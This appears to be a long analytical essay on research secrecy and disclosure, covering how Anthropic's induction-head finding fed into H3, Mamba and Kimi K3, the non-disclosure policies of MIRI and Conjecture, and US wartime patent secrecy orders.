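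| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Standard Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

H3 performed almost as well as the Transformer, and the hybrid beat the Transformer by one point. On a different collection of text, a 2.7-billion-parameter hybrid scored 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer.

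H3 without attention performed worse than expected from its perplexity. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the smallest pure H3 model averaged 40.4, the smallest GPT-Neo averaged 50.8, and the hybrid of H3 and attention of the same size averaged 53.9.

### How much the safety finding contributed

Fu and colleagues credited Anthropic's paper with inspiring their tests. They credited the multiplications to *linear attention*, a 2020 approximation of attention that uses less compute, and associative recall to a 2016 paper. Much of the speed came from a new algorithm unrelated to induction heads.

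The H3 paper's results show roughly how much the finding mattered. Gated State Spaces scored 6.8% on the induction test, where guessing would score 5%. Its perplexity was three points worse than H3's, but the gap shrank to 0.2 points when both models had two attention layers added, and the Gated State Spaces hybrid also beat the Transformer. Attention layers can already do induction, so a layer designed to imitate them adds little when a few real ones are present. The finding therefore helped most with the pure H3 model, which still lost to the Transformer, and contributed very little to the H3 hybrid that beat it.

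The test was also an imperfect guide to language ability. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both artificial tasks but worse on real text.

Fu and colleagues might well have found the same weakness without Anthropic, because the 2016 test was public and both older designs did much worse than attention on it. The induction test made the failure easier to notice, and Anthropic's paper gave a reason to think the failure mattered for language. That probably saved some months, though there is no way to confirm it.

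### From H3 to Kimi K3

The idea spread quickly among academics. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They chose their design using recall and induction tests that they traced to interpretability research. Their model of 335 million parameters matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. That December, Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023) made the update rule depend on the current token, so that a model could store a name and skip the filler around it. They based this change on intuition from the induction test and a copying test. Mamba with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as a Transformer of similar size.

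Mamba could solve the induction test on sequences of more than a million tokens, but that test requires remembering only one item, which is easier than remembering many. In *Linear Transformers with Learnable Kernel Functions are Better In-Context Models* (2024), Mamba failed a test with many pairs and many questions at every model size tried. That weakness helps explain why later designers kept some attention layers, as Fu and colleagues had.

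Other researchers created Gated DeltaNet by combining a later version of Mamba with the delta rule, a method from around 1960 that corrects what a memory already holds before adding to it. The Chinese company Moonshot refined Gated DeltaNet into Kimi Delta Attention. Moonshot's October 2025 report, *Kimi Linear*, described the first hybrid of this kind to outperform full attention in fair comparisons.

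Moonshot then used the layer in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describe it as by far the biggest open-weight model at the time. It uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. The November update, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69 and changed only the other 24, which now look up at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said that its architectural changes, together with better data and training methods, made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor.

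So a distant descendant of H3 has reached the frontier, at least among open-weight models. Induction heads probably deserve little of the credit, since linear attention and the delta rule are both older than Anthropic's paper, and Moonshot has not said how much of the 2.5 came from the new layer. Two smaller ideas did survive. hfviewer (2026), a site that charts model designs, notes that Kimi Delta Attention includes short convolutions, which do much the same job as H3's one-step memory. Designers also still use recall tests. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) tested small models on memorising up to 1,024 pairs, and its best gated version got 57% of the answers right at that length.

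### Whether to publish interpretability research

H3 alarmed some safety researchers when it came out, and was one of the reasons Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote an April 2023 forum post on whether to publish interpretability research at all. They argued that there is no general answer, and that a lab should compare how much each result helps alignment with how much it helps capability. They recommended publishing widely when the capability risk is low, and otherwise sharing the result first with a small group of trusted people and organisations.

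Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a firmer policy that spring in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He wanted researchers to keep their work private once it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to that point and still needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that interpretability good enough to make AI safe would produce serious capability gains first, so researchers would have to stop sharing their work openly before they succeeded.

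A critic in another forum debate argued that interpretability had caused almost no capability spillover, and asked for one example of a major advance that had depended on it. Someone suggested Hyena. Chan took a view similar to the critic's in a reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3. He knew of several papers that credited interpretability, but of no resulting advance that had lasted as models grew. Kimi K3 weakens that argument a little, because related designs have now lasted at very large scale, but doesn't overturn it, because interpretability's contribution was small.

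The critic also proposed settling such questions by applying a method and measuring whether it improves safety scores, general ability or both. Ren and colleagues later made a related comparison across whole benchmarks. The critic's test would be sensible for a new training method, but the discovery of induction heads changed no model's score, because it was an explanation. Only the blended-key experiment would have shown an effect, and mostly in tiny models.

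A better argument for publishing is that far fewer people work on interpretability than on making AI more capable, so an extra finding should speed up the smaller field proportionally more. Opponents answered that the larger field has more people ready to exploit the finding, and that capability problems are easier. One participant in the discussion of H3 thought that papers using interpretability for capability already far outnumbered those using it for alignment. But if capability gains are easy to find, one more route to them may add little, while a workable route to alignment could be worth a great deal. Neither side had numbers to show which effect was larger.

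The same participant suggested researchers study narrower questions, such as how models represent values, and report only the results that bear on them. This would probably reduce spillover, but it would also have ruled out the induction-head study, which began as an open-ended attempt to understand Transformers. Researchers who study only narrow questions can also miss problems that nobody knew to look for.

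Interpretability now contributes to training more directly than it did to H3. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, for example, describes methods that retrain only a small part of a model. It would now be hard to argue that spillover is close to zero. Still, some of these methods require only measuring which components are changing most, not understanding what they do. The methods also seem more useful for adapting an existing model with little compute than for building the strongest one. They strengthen the case for checking each method before release, but not yet for closing the field.

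### Sharing within a trusted circle

Soares and the April post proposed versions of the same middle course. Soares imagined a network across several organisations whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use their understanding to advance the frontier. This form of restriction appeals because researchers could still check each other's work. A commenter suggested adding non-disclosure agreements, lists of approved people and a forum off the public internet. Conjecture, a London startup, had already tried formal levels of disclosure.

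The induction-head case shows how hard it would be to know when to use such a circle. In March 2022 the finding concerned a simple copying mechanism, most firmly established in very small models. A reviewer would probably have classed it as low-risk, and later events suggest that would have been right. If a more cautious reviewer had restricted the paper to the circle, Stanford's model designers would not have seen it, but they would still have had the 2016 recall test. The finding would also have been hard to keep secret, because a researcher can explain an induction head in one sentence.

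Secrecy may also harm interpretability more than it harms other fields. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that the field produces tools as well as insights, and that software improves because thousands of people use it, report problems and make small fixes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models. That trade seems too generous if the six months are certain and the tools are not. But the point about tools is sound, and fifty trusted people would find far fewer faults than the users of a public project.

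A trusted circle makes more sense for a narrower kind of result, such as a method that reliably raises general ability and that a few safety teams could use immediately. Its members could test the method while deciding whether to release it. They would need to agree on a date for that decision, or the temporary restriction could easily become permanent.

### Four years in the open

Anthropic did not try to contain the finding, so its holding time was zero. Outsiders took nine months to turn it into a new design and more than four years to put a distantly related design into a model of Kimi K3's size. Most of that time was spent on engineering, and a few months of secrecy at the start would have made little difference to how long that took.

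Skilled model designers used the finding, first at universities and later, indirectly, at Moonshot. They belong in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" because they could apply the result immediately but perhaps were not looking for it. They then published their own work, some of it with code and trained models, and a rule that bound only Anthropic would not have applied to it.

Publication did not hinder protective research. Outside groups could test the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning, and the 2025 study supplied the causal evidence in larger models that the original paper lacked. Fu and colleagues also provided an unplanned check, since a theory is more likely to be true if it helps people build something that works.

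There is little evidence that the discovery changed Anthropic's purpose. In the 2023 debate, one participant guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team felt pressure to produce work that would help colleagues improve the company's models, while another thought the team chose its own direction. Neither offered documents or testimony. Anthropic published the finding, so it at least gained no exclusive advantage from it.

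## Non-disclosure by default at MIRI and Conjecture

The labs that developed RLHF and discovered induction heads published both without trying to contain them. Two safety-focused organisations have tried keeping their work private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, stopped publishing most of its research in 2018. Conjecture, the London startup, adopted a more detailed non-disclosure policy in 2022. Both worried that other people would use their discoveries to build more capable AI.

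### MIRI changes its default

MIRI (2018) announced the change that November in a post under Soares's name. Most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually make that decision because it expected the release to have a specific benefit for safety. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers publicly online, even before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction so far to worries about openness.

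MIRI had already been checking its results for danger one at a time. Anna Salamon, a board member, said it tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was harmless before publishing it. Under the new policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues and worry about its dangers only if somebody wanted to publish it.

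Much of the research aimed at what MIRI called *deconfusion*, clarifying a concept until people can reason about it without talking nonsense. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about infinity, but students can now learn definitions that resolve the confusion. MIRI hoped to do the same for concepts such as "optimization". Since 2017 it had also been writing software, and the most ambitious goal of that work was an alternative to gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters that trains today's neural networks. MIRI wanted the alternative to be as widely useful but much easier to understand and control.

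MIRI used two older ideas to explain why it couldn't tell whether such work was safe to share. One was interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If the side of a square is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres long, its area is between 8.41 and 9.61 square metres. The method shows how large the error could be, but it doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should share them as widely as possible.

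MIRI's other comparison was with probability theory. Probability theory alone isn't enough to build a system that sorts pictures of cats, and a programmer can build one without thinking much about the theory. But the people who invented modern machine learning relied on it heavily. MIRI thought a successful theory of controllable optimization might likewise lead to more capable AI, perhaps five or ten years later and by a route nobody had foreseen. It therefore wanted to delay publication, potentially for a very long time.

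Probability theory shows how hard it is to predict follow-on work, but it's a weak argument for secrecy. Pascal and Fermat worked out the basics in 1654, about three centuries before anyone built a neural network that could learn. Keeping their letters private for ten years would have made no difference to AI, and a much longer delay would have held back insurance, medicine and physics.

MIRI also conceded that the danger was smaller if powerful AI was close, because a new theory would not have time to influence how people built it. Yet MIRI wanted to work quickly partly because powerful AI might be close. Soares answered that MIRI's researchers disagreed about the timing, and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI came soon. This is reasonable, but it means that the worry about capabilities matters most if powerful AI is far off, which is when MIRI had the least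 reason to hurry.

### Thinking in private

MIRI's other reasons for the policy had to do with speed. MIRI thought that explaining its work to outsiders would take a lot of time and help them very little, because the work was still at an early stage. It was like Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, before James Clerk Maxwell condensed his discoveries into a few equations.

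MIRI also argued that researchers think more freely when nobody expects them to publish. Many of its staff knew that an alignment idea might help capabilities, so they avoided whole areas of thought before working out whether those areas were dangerous. MIRI had held retreats, and set aside rooms, where everyone understood that conversations would stay private, and researchers reported that their brainstorming there was deeper and broader.

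This is plausible and hard for an outsider to disprove, but the evidence is thin. It consists of reports from people who worked at MIRI, including Soares, with no comparison group. Two years later, MIRI (2020) noted that small retreats often led to unusually productive conversations and attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length, so secrecy may have contributed less than it seemed to.

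People close to MIRI also described the policy differently. One said that work should be made public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. In another discussion, a commenter suggested that many researchers found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say. Someone who knew MIRI from the inside replied that the secrecy was compulsory. A policy that frees people to think in private could also make them nervous in other settings.

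MIRI expected to pay substantial costs:

- It would be harder to attract researchers and to find out, by working with them, who was good.
- Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from MIRI's insights as it had them.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would have less work to look at when deciding whether to give.
- Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and strain relationships.

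MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment. It was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, because few of them seemed to use its ideas. It thought the other three drawbacks would probably apply in full, but it still expected the policy to speed up its research overall.

### The research fails

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI attributed this partly to slow progress, which mattered because it thought alignment research had a deadline. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments.

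Secrecy may not have caused the failure, because MIRI was trying to replace the foundations of machine learning with a small team, and most projects that ambitious fail whether or not anyone publishes the details. But the promised increase in speed was not enough, and the policy may have made mistakes harder to find. Soares did not know whether his team had carried out the project badly, chosen a problem that was too hard or started from a flawed theory. If MIRI had published the theory, an outside mathematician might have been able to tell him.

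The failure also left other researchers with little to learn from. They can't tell whether the theory was wrong, in which case a second team could spend three years making the same mistake, or whether it was sound and MIRI implemented it badly, in which case better engineers might want to try again. MIRI had a reason to keep quiet, since some of its researchers still believed in the theory, but that reason weakens every year that nobody uses the theory.

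MIRI still published some of its research. In 2020 it released Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, a mathematical way to describe an agent and its surroundings without assuming a fixed boundary between them. It also published work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on how to reason when none of the explanations under consideration is exactly right. Evan Hubinger wrote a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI. Unlike the main project, these could benefit from outside criticism.

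The predicted harm to hiring and funding is harder to find. MIRI's staff and spending both peaked in 2020, when it spent $7.7 million. By its December update that year, it had received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and it chose not to hold a formal fundraiser. A few large donors were willing to pay for research that the public could not see, though MIRI might have raised more if it had published more.

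### From closed research to public campaigning

In early 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It no longer expected alignment researchers to succeed in time, and the public had responded to its warnings better than it had predicted. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's longer-term advantage was still in research.

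The change reversed much of what MIRI had said in 2018, when Soares wrote that too much of the field was already doing outreach and that MIRI should work only on the technical problem. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

Later that year MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a goal of $6 million. It raised $3.4 million including matching funds, which MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) called the strongest fundraising result in its history. Further gifts helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves. This is weak evidence of how donors feel about secrecy, because by then they were mostly paying for books, interviews and draft treaties that anyone could read.

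The fundraiser prompted an unusually direct exchange about secrecy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with donors who care about measurable results, asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the last several years. The commenter accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, but suggested that MIRI could at least say what type of project each one was, how many hours had been spent on it and whether it was still going.

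Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that people overestimated how much of MIRI's silence came from fear of advancing capabilities. He said MIRI did not publish complete lists mainly because it wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each one, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

The commenter then asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, and what the failures implied about its ability to run the next one. Sabien counted the older theoretical research, much of it public, and the book as clear successes. Sabien said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had "resulted in (essentially) nothing" but had still been the right bet. Sabien also thought that MIRI was good at estimating its projects' chances of success, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the estimates.

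### Judging a lab that does not publish

Silence from an open lab is a bad sign, but silence from a secretive lab tells an outsider much less. Let *s* be the chance, in the outsider's opinion, that a project will succeed, and let *r* be the share of successes that the lab would publish. If the lab publishes nothing, the chance that it has succeeded in secret is

*s*(1 − *r*) / [*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)]

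Suppose *s*, the initial chance of a success, is 20%. If the lab publishes 90% of its successes, silence lowers that chance to about 2%. If it publishes only 30%, silence lowers it to about 15%. A donor who began with high hopes for the secretive lab could keep most of them for years without learning anything.

A lab that keeps its research private can still admit failure publicly, as MIRI did in 2020. That admission is fairly credible because it was embarrassing and MIRI gained nothing obvious by making it. A claim of secret success would deserve much less trust. MIRI reported "steady progress" in 2019, which looked like a mildly good sign at the time, but a year later its leaders gave up on the project as their main work.

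One researcher whose work MIRI funded argued that outsiders can judge an organisation by its public output and treat its secret work like management overhead, a cost that might or might not help produce that output. This works well for deciding whether past donations were worth it, but badly for predicting what the secret projects will achieve, since MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

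A funder can also ask an expert to review the work in confidence. Open Philanthropy did something like this when it gave MIRI $3.75 million, before MIRI adopted its policy. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a forum critique, quotes the foundation as saying that it had relied largely on an expert reviewer but did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. The critique objected that this conflicted with the foundation's professed transparency. A confidential review can inform the donor without revealing a dangerous result, but everyone else then has to trust an anonymous expert as well as a secretive lab.

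The commenter's proposal in 2025 would have been an improvement with little downside. Knowing that MIRI spent 20,000 hours on a project and then dropped it would probably not help anyone build more capable AI. The type of project is a little more sensitive, because competitors could use it to decide where to look. For most projects, though, a broad label such as "new training methods" would be enough for donors and too vague for anyone else to use.

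### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture, by contrast came to secrecy after working in the open. In 2019, as a student, he built a system to train a model like GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version. He then co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source group whose GPT-Neo models later served as the Transformer benchmark for H3. He found it hard to contain risky ideas in a community that worked in public. When Conjecture launched, he said it kept ideas secret by default so that sharing them would be a deliberate choice, because nobody can take back an idea once it has spread.

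Conjecture later published its internal policy so that outsiders could hold it to account and other labs could copy or improve the policy. The policy covers *infohazards*, by which Conjecture means information that could make human-level AI arrive sooner. Conjecture thought some of its alignment researchers were certain to come across such information.

Conjecture's policy covers, for example, code, techniques or theories that make training faster. It also covers the fact that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a technique somebody else has already published. A competitor reading hundreds of papers could use that information to learn which ones a well-informed lab takes seriously.

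When a project begins, its leader and an "appointed infohazard coordinator", who was Leahy, choose one of three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before the project moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only people named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as another safety lab | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
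| Public | Anyone | Does not apply |

Every secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and any details they may discuss more widely. The coordinator has access to every project. Anyone may ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. To add a person to a secret project, a member first speaks to the project's leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can veto the newcomer even if everyone else agrees.

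The rules for release are strict. If each of ten people on a project independently has a 90% chance of supporting its release, the chance that all ten will agree is only 35%. Conjecture also planned to consult outsiders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger before making anything public, though it had not yet confirmed the list. This would have given it some of the outside scrutiny that MIRI's main project lacked, at least for work its own staff already wanted to publish.

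Anyone who intentionally broke the rules, including a senior manager, faced immediate dismissal. Conjecture treated honest mistakes more leniently because it wanted people to report them quickly. The coordinator decided whether a leak was intentional, but if Leahy was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide. Staff also signed non-disclosure agreements.

Much of the policy concerns ordinary human weaknesses. It warns employees that online documents keep their old versions, and tells them not to brag about secrets to romantic partners. Most of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with one another, and Conjecture recognised that they would find it hard not to discuss their work. It considered giving people a mixture of secret and open projects, partly out of concern for them and partly because lonely employees are more likely to leak secrets.

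Conjecture did not design the policy to stop spies and left that to separate security rules. Like a rule that covers only papers, the policy also puts few limits on what the company itself may build with a discovery.

### How many people can keep a secret?

Conjecture limited access because "trust does not scale". If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, and there are *n* people, then

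probability that nobody leaks = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

If 30 people are each 95% reliable at keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people, and the same formula works for smaller groups.

| Each person's reliability | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

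This is a good argument for telling five people instead of thirty. But the formula assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that one person's chance of leaking is the same whatever the others do. In a real company, people leak for shared reasons, such as low morale or a quarrel with management.

Suppose morale is good 90% of the time and bad the other 10%, and each person is 99% reliable when it is good but only 59% reliable when it is bad. Average reliability is still 95%. With good morale, all 30 people keep the secret 74% of the time, and with bad morale somebody almost certainly leaks. The overall chance that nobody leaks is 0.9 × 74%, or about 67%, compared with 21% if each person were independently 95% reliable. A lab in this position should perhaps worry less about how many people know the secret and more about their morale, which fits Conjecture's concern about lonely employees.

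Differences in reliability matter too. If 30 people are each 99% reliable, the chance that nobody leaks is 74%. If one of them is only 50% reliable, it falls to 37%. Removing that person from the list would raise it to about 75%, while removing the other 29 would raise it only to 50%.

The figures also leave out time, though Conjecture did point out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If 95% is each person's reliability for one year, the chance that 30 people keep a secret for five years is 0.95<sup>150</sup>, or about 1 in 2,200. Leaks also differ in how much damage they do. A remark to a spouse might go no further, while a remark to a rival's engineer might save the rival six months. Somebody else may also discover the same thing even if all 30 people keep quiet.

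Narrow access also keeps ideas from people whose thinking they could help. Conjecture thought that 99% of ideas were valuable only in this way, as "brain food" rather than solutions. To keep the system manageable, it applied secrecy to whole projects instead of individual ideas, and accepted that this would hide some harmless ideas along with the dangerous ones.

### What became of Conjecture

Conjecture was a for-profit company from the start, with about $10 million from venture capitalists, and by late 2024 it was looking for customers. According to Conjecture's *Applications*, the applications team turned its best research into products for businesses. Its *Tactics* advertised a tool for building AI programs whose every step a user could review. That December, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out plans for 2025 and beyond but still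 warned that AI's current path was dangerous.

Those plans did not last long. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, as its US director. It isn't clear how long Conjecture kept to its disclosure rules, or how many secrets it had.

The closure exposes a gap in the policy. A company can't threaten to dismiss people who no longer work for it, and once it has closed, it may have nobody left to enforce its non-disclosure agreements. Conjecture had also relied on reputation, expecting that anyone who leaked would lose the trust of a small field. That may still restrain people who stay in alignment research, but it will matter less to those who leave the field. A lab that keeps dangerous secrets should decide in advance who will look after them if it runs out of money.

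### Secrecy that was never really tested

MIRI has apparently kept the technical details of its main project private since 2018. But few people outside MIRI seem to have wanted them, and the project failed, so withholding them for so long may have averted very little harm. In the earlier formula, *h* was probably close to zero, in which case a longer *T* makes withholding worse. Conjecture's holding time is unknown.

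Neither organisation is known to have suffered a serious leak. People who left MIRI still knew what they had learned there, as those who left Conjecture presumably did. Both policies applied only to people who had agreed to them, unlike the secrecy that governments have imposed on inventors by law.

Non-disclosure most clearly harmed MIRI's own research, which went without outside criticism for years, and other researchers, who still don't know why that research failed. It also made it harder for donors to tell good work from bad, although this hurt MIRI less than it expected. These harms might be justified for a finished method that would immediately make AI systems more capable. They are hard to justify for a theory that is years from any use and badly needs correcting, unless the lab can find a few trusted critics to share it with.

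Secrecy does not seem to have led MIRI into commercial work. MIRI had no product to sell, and it stopped focusing on research because it had lost hope of finishing it in time. Conjecture did start selling products, but more likely because of its investors than its disclosure rules. Anthropic, which also reviews its research internally before release, has far more to gain commercially from the findings it withholds.

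## American secrecy orders on wartime patents

A government can impose secrecy on people who never agreed to it, which MIRI and Conjecture cannot do. From July 1940, the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders on patent applications, and it lifted nearly all of them together when the Second World War ended. Economists have used the surviving records to estimate how well the secrecy worked and how much later invention it prevented, which nobody can do for MIRI or Conjecture.

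### How an order worked

A secrecy order stopped examination of the patent application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. At first the penalty for violating an order was loss of patent rights, and in 1941 Congress added up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could not appeal. They could offer the invention to the government, but could seek payment for its use only if they eventually received a patent.

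*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes a procedure that favored secrecy. Patent examiners sent any application that seemed relevant to national defense to reviewers from four wartime agencies. Any one agency's recommendation was enough to impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one early, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in force. Conjecture's rule that everyone on a project must agree to its release also favors secrecy.

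By mid-June 1945 the Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, about one for every 25 applications. In the peak year for each field, it sealed 91% of applications in nuclear reactions, 71% in cryptography and just over 60% in both radar and synthetic resins and rubber. Most of these technologies also had civilian uses. An order could also threaten its recipient's patent rights abroad. National Cash Register risked losing rights in Britain because the American order forbade it to pursue an application there.

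### Why the end of the war made a natural experiment

On 30 November 1945 the Patent Office lifted every remaining secrecy order except those the reviewing agencies had asked to keep. Fewer than 800 were left by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

The mass lifting of secrecy orders helps researchers separate the effects of secrecy from the importance of the inventions. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited these more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year, so a simple comparison would make secrecy look good for an invention. The date the war ended, however, had nothing to do with any particular invention. Someone who applied in 1940 might have had to keep quiet for five years, while someone who applied in the spring of 1945 had to wait only a few months. This is a *natural experiment*, in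 which outside events varied the length of secrecy much as an experimenter would have.

Gross searched the archives of three wartime agencies and identified 8,475 patent applications with secrecy orders, about three-quarters of all those under such orders. The Patent Office had granted 6,353 of them by 1979. He compared these with other patents from the same field and year, including 13,131 that reviewers had considered for secrecy and cleared. He left out patents from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because the mass lifting of secrecy orders did not apply to them.

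A secrecy order added about two and a half years to the usual wait for a patent for applications filed in 1940, and ten months for those filed in 1943. It added no detectable delay for applications filed in 1945. If secrecy holds back later invention, the effect should be largest for patents from early in the war.

### Fewer people built on the secret inventions

Gross measured follow-on work mainly by counting citations. A published patent cites earlier patents on closely related inventions, so an invention that others develop further tends to collect citations. Patent examiners chose most of these citations at the time, so a citation shows similar work but does not prove that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

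He found an effect among patent owners who had no wartime research contract with the government. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than similar patents that reviewers had cleared. Their secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as you would expect of important inventions that had been secret only briefly. The difference of 12.9 points is about 15% of the average patent's 86% chance of being cited.

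Two checks suggest that secrecy caused the missing citations. The cleared patents show no such trend, and neither do owners' citations of their own earlier patents, which fits because owners already knew what their secret patents contained. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, a gap that Gross calls a "lost generation" of inventions. The gap then faded as people took up the secret work.

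Patents did not list their citations before February 1947, so citation counts leave out any earlier follow-on work. Gross also tracked how often later patent titles used new technical terms, which doesn't depend on citations, and found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. But he found no effect of the orders on the number of patents that later received many citations. The orders seem to have affected whether anyone built on modest inventions more than whether anyone built on major ones. The fields with the most orders also grew quickly before and after the war, so the total loss to American invention may have been small.

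He found no effect on government contractors either. Contractors had a customer for their secret inventions and could ask permission to share them with trusted people, especially military suppliers. Contractors also differed from other firms in many other ways, so this is only a hint that restricting a discovery to chosen users does less damage than withholding it from almost everyone.

### Firms changed fields

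Gross also examined whether firms kept patenting in the fields where they had received orders. The table compares a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret with a firm that had almost none made secret. It shows the difference between the two firms in how much their chance of patenting in that field changed from the early 1930s.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −25 points |
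| No wartime research contract | −40 points | −26 points |
| Wartime research contract | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 points | −40 points |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Small firms that had worked in only one field before the war were also much more likely to stop patenting altogether. Large firms could move their engineers to other work.

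Some of the effect on small firms may be an artefact. A firm whose only wartime application in a field became secret has a secrecy rate of 100%, but a firm that patents so rarely might well have made no application there in the next five years anyway. The firms may also have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross argues, reasonably but indirectly, that they probably did less research, because if firms had only switched to trade secrets, the effect should have shown up most at large firms.

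He looked for evidence about sales in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the company with the most secrecy orders. He searched five catalogues published between 1938 and 1956 for 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The secrecy orders seem to have kept some products off the market for a few years, though customers may have been able to buy substitutes from other companies.

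### Did the knowledge stay hidden?

Secret knowledge is hard to track, but people who learn about a new technology usually start using its vocabulary. Gross therefore took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. Examples in his summary of the study include "radar", "fission" and "penicillin". He measured how often each stem appeared each year in the full text of non-secret patents and in books that Google has scanned.

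Before 1945, use of the words from secret patents grew no faster than use of the other new words. It jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the scanned books, words from patents that reviewers had considered but cleared showed no such jump. Gross concludes that the orders kept the technology out of public view.

That seems right, but the orders were only part of wartime secrecy. The government had also classified its own military research and released much of it after the war, which would have made some of these words more common anyway. Not all the subjects were secret, either. Alexander Fleming had named penicillin in print in 1929, and physicists had published papers on fission in 1939. For words like these, the test measures how much people wrote about a subject, not whether they knew it existed.

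The test also can't detect spying, because spies don't normally publish what they steal. Soviet agents obtained detailed plans of the atomic bomb during the war, despite far stricter security than most patent applicants had. The orders may have worked well against ordinary competitors but badly against the foreign governments they were meant to stop.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the system permanent. An order now lasts a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely, and inventors can appeal. The Patent Office can keep examining the application but cannot publish it or grant the patent.

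*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2023) estimates the effect of these later orders. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so the paper counts citations to the earlier inventions that the secret patents built on. Suppose an engineer improves an antenna from 1980, and the government makes the improvement secret in 1985. Other people can't build on the improvement, but they can still build on the original antenna. The paper would compare that antenna with a second one from 1980 that had received exactly as many citations by 1985, but whose improvement was not secret. If the order held back work in the area, the first antenna should receive fewer citations than the second after 1985.

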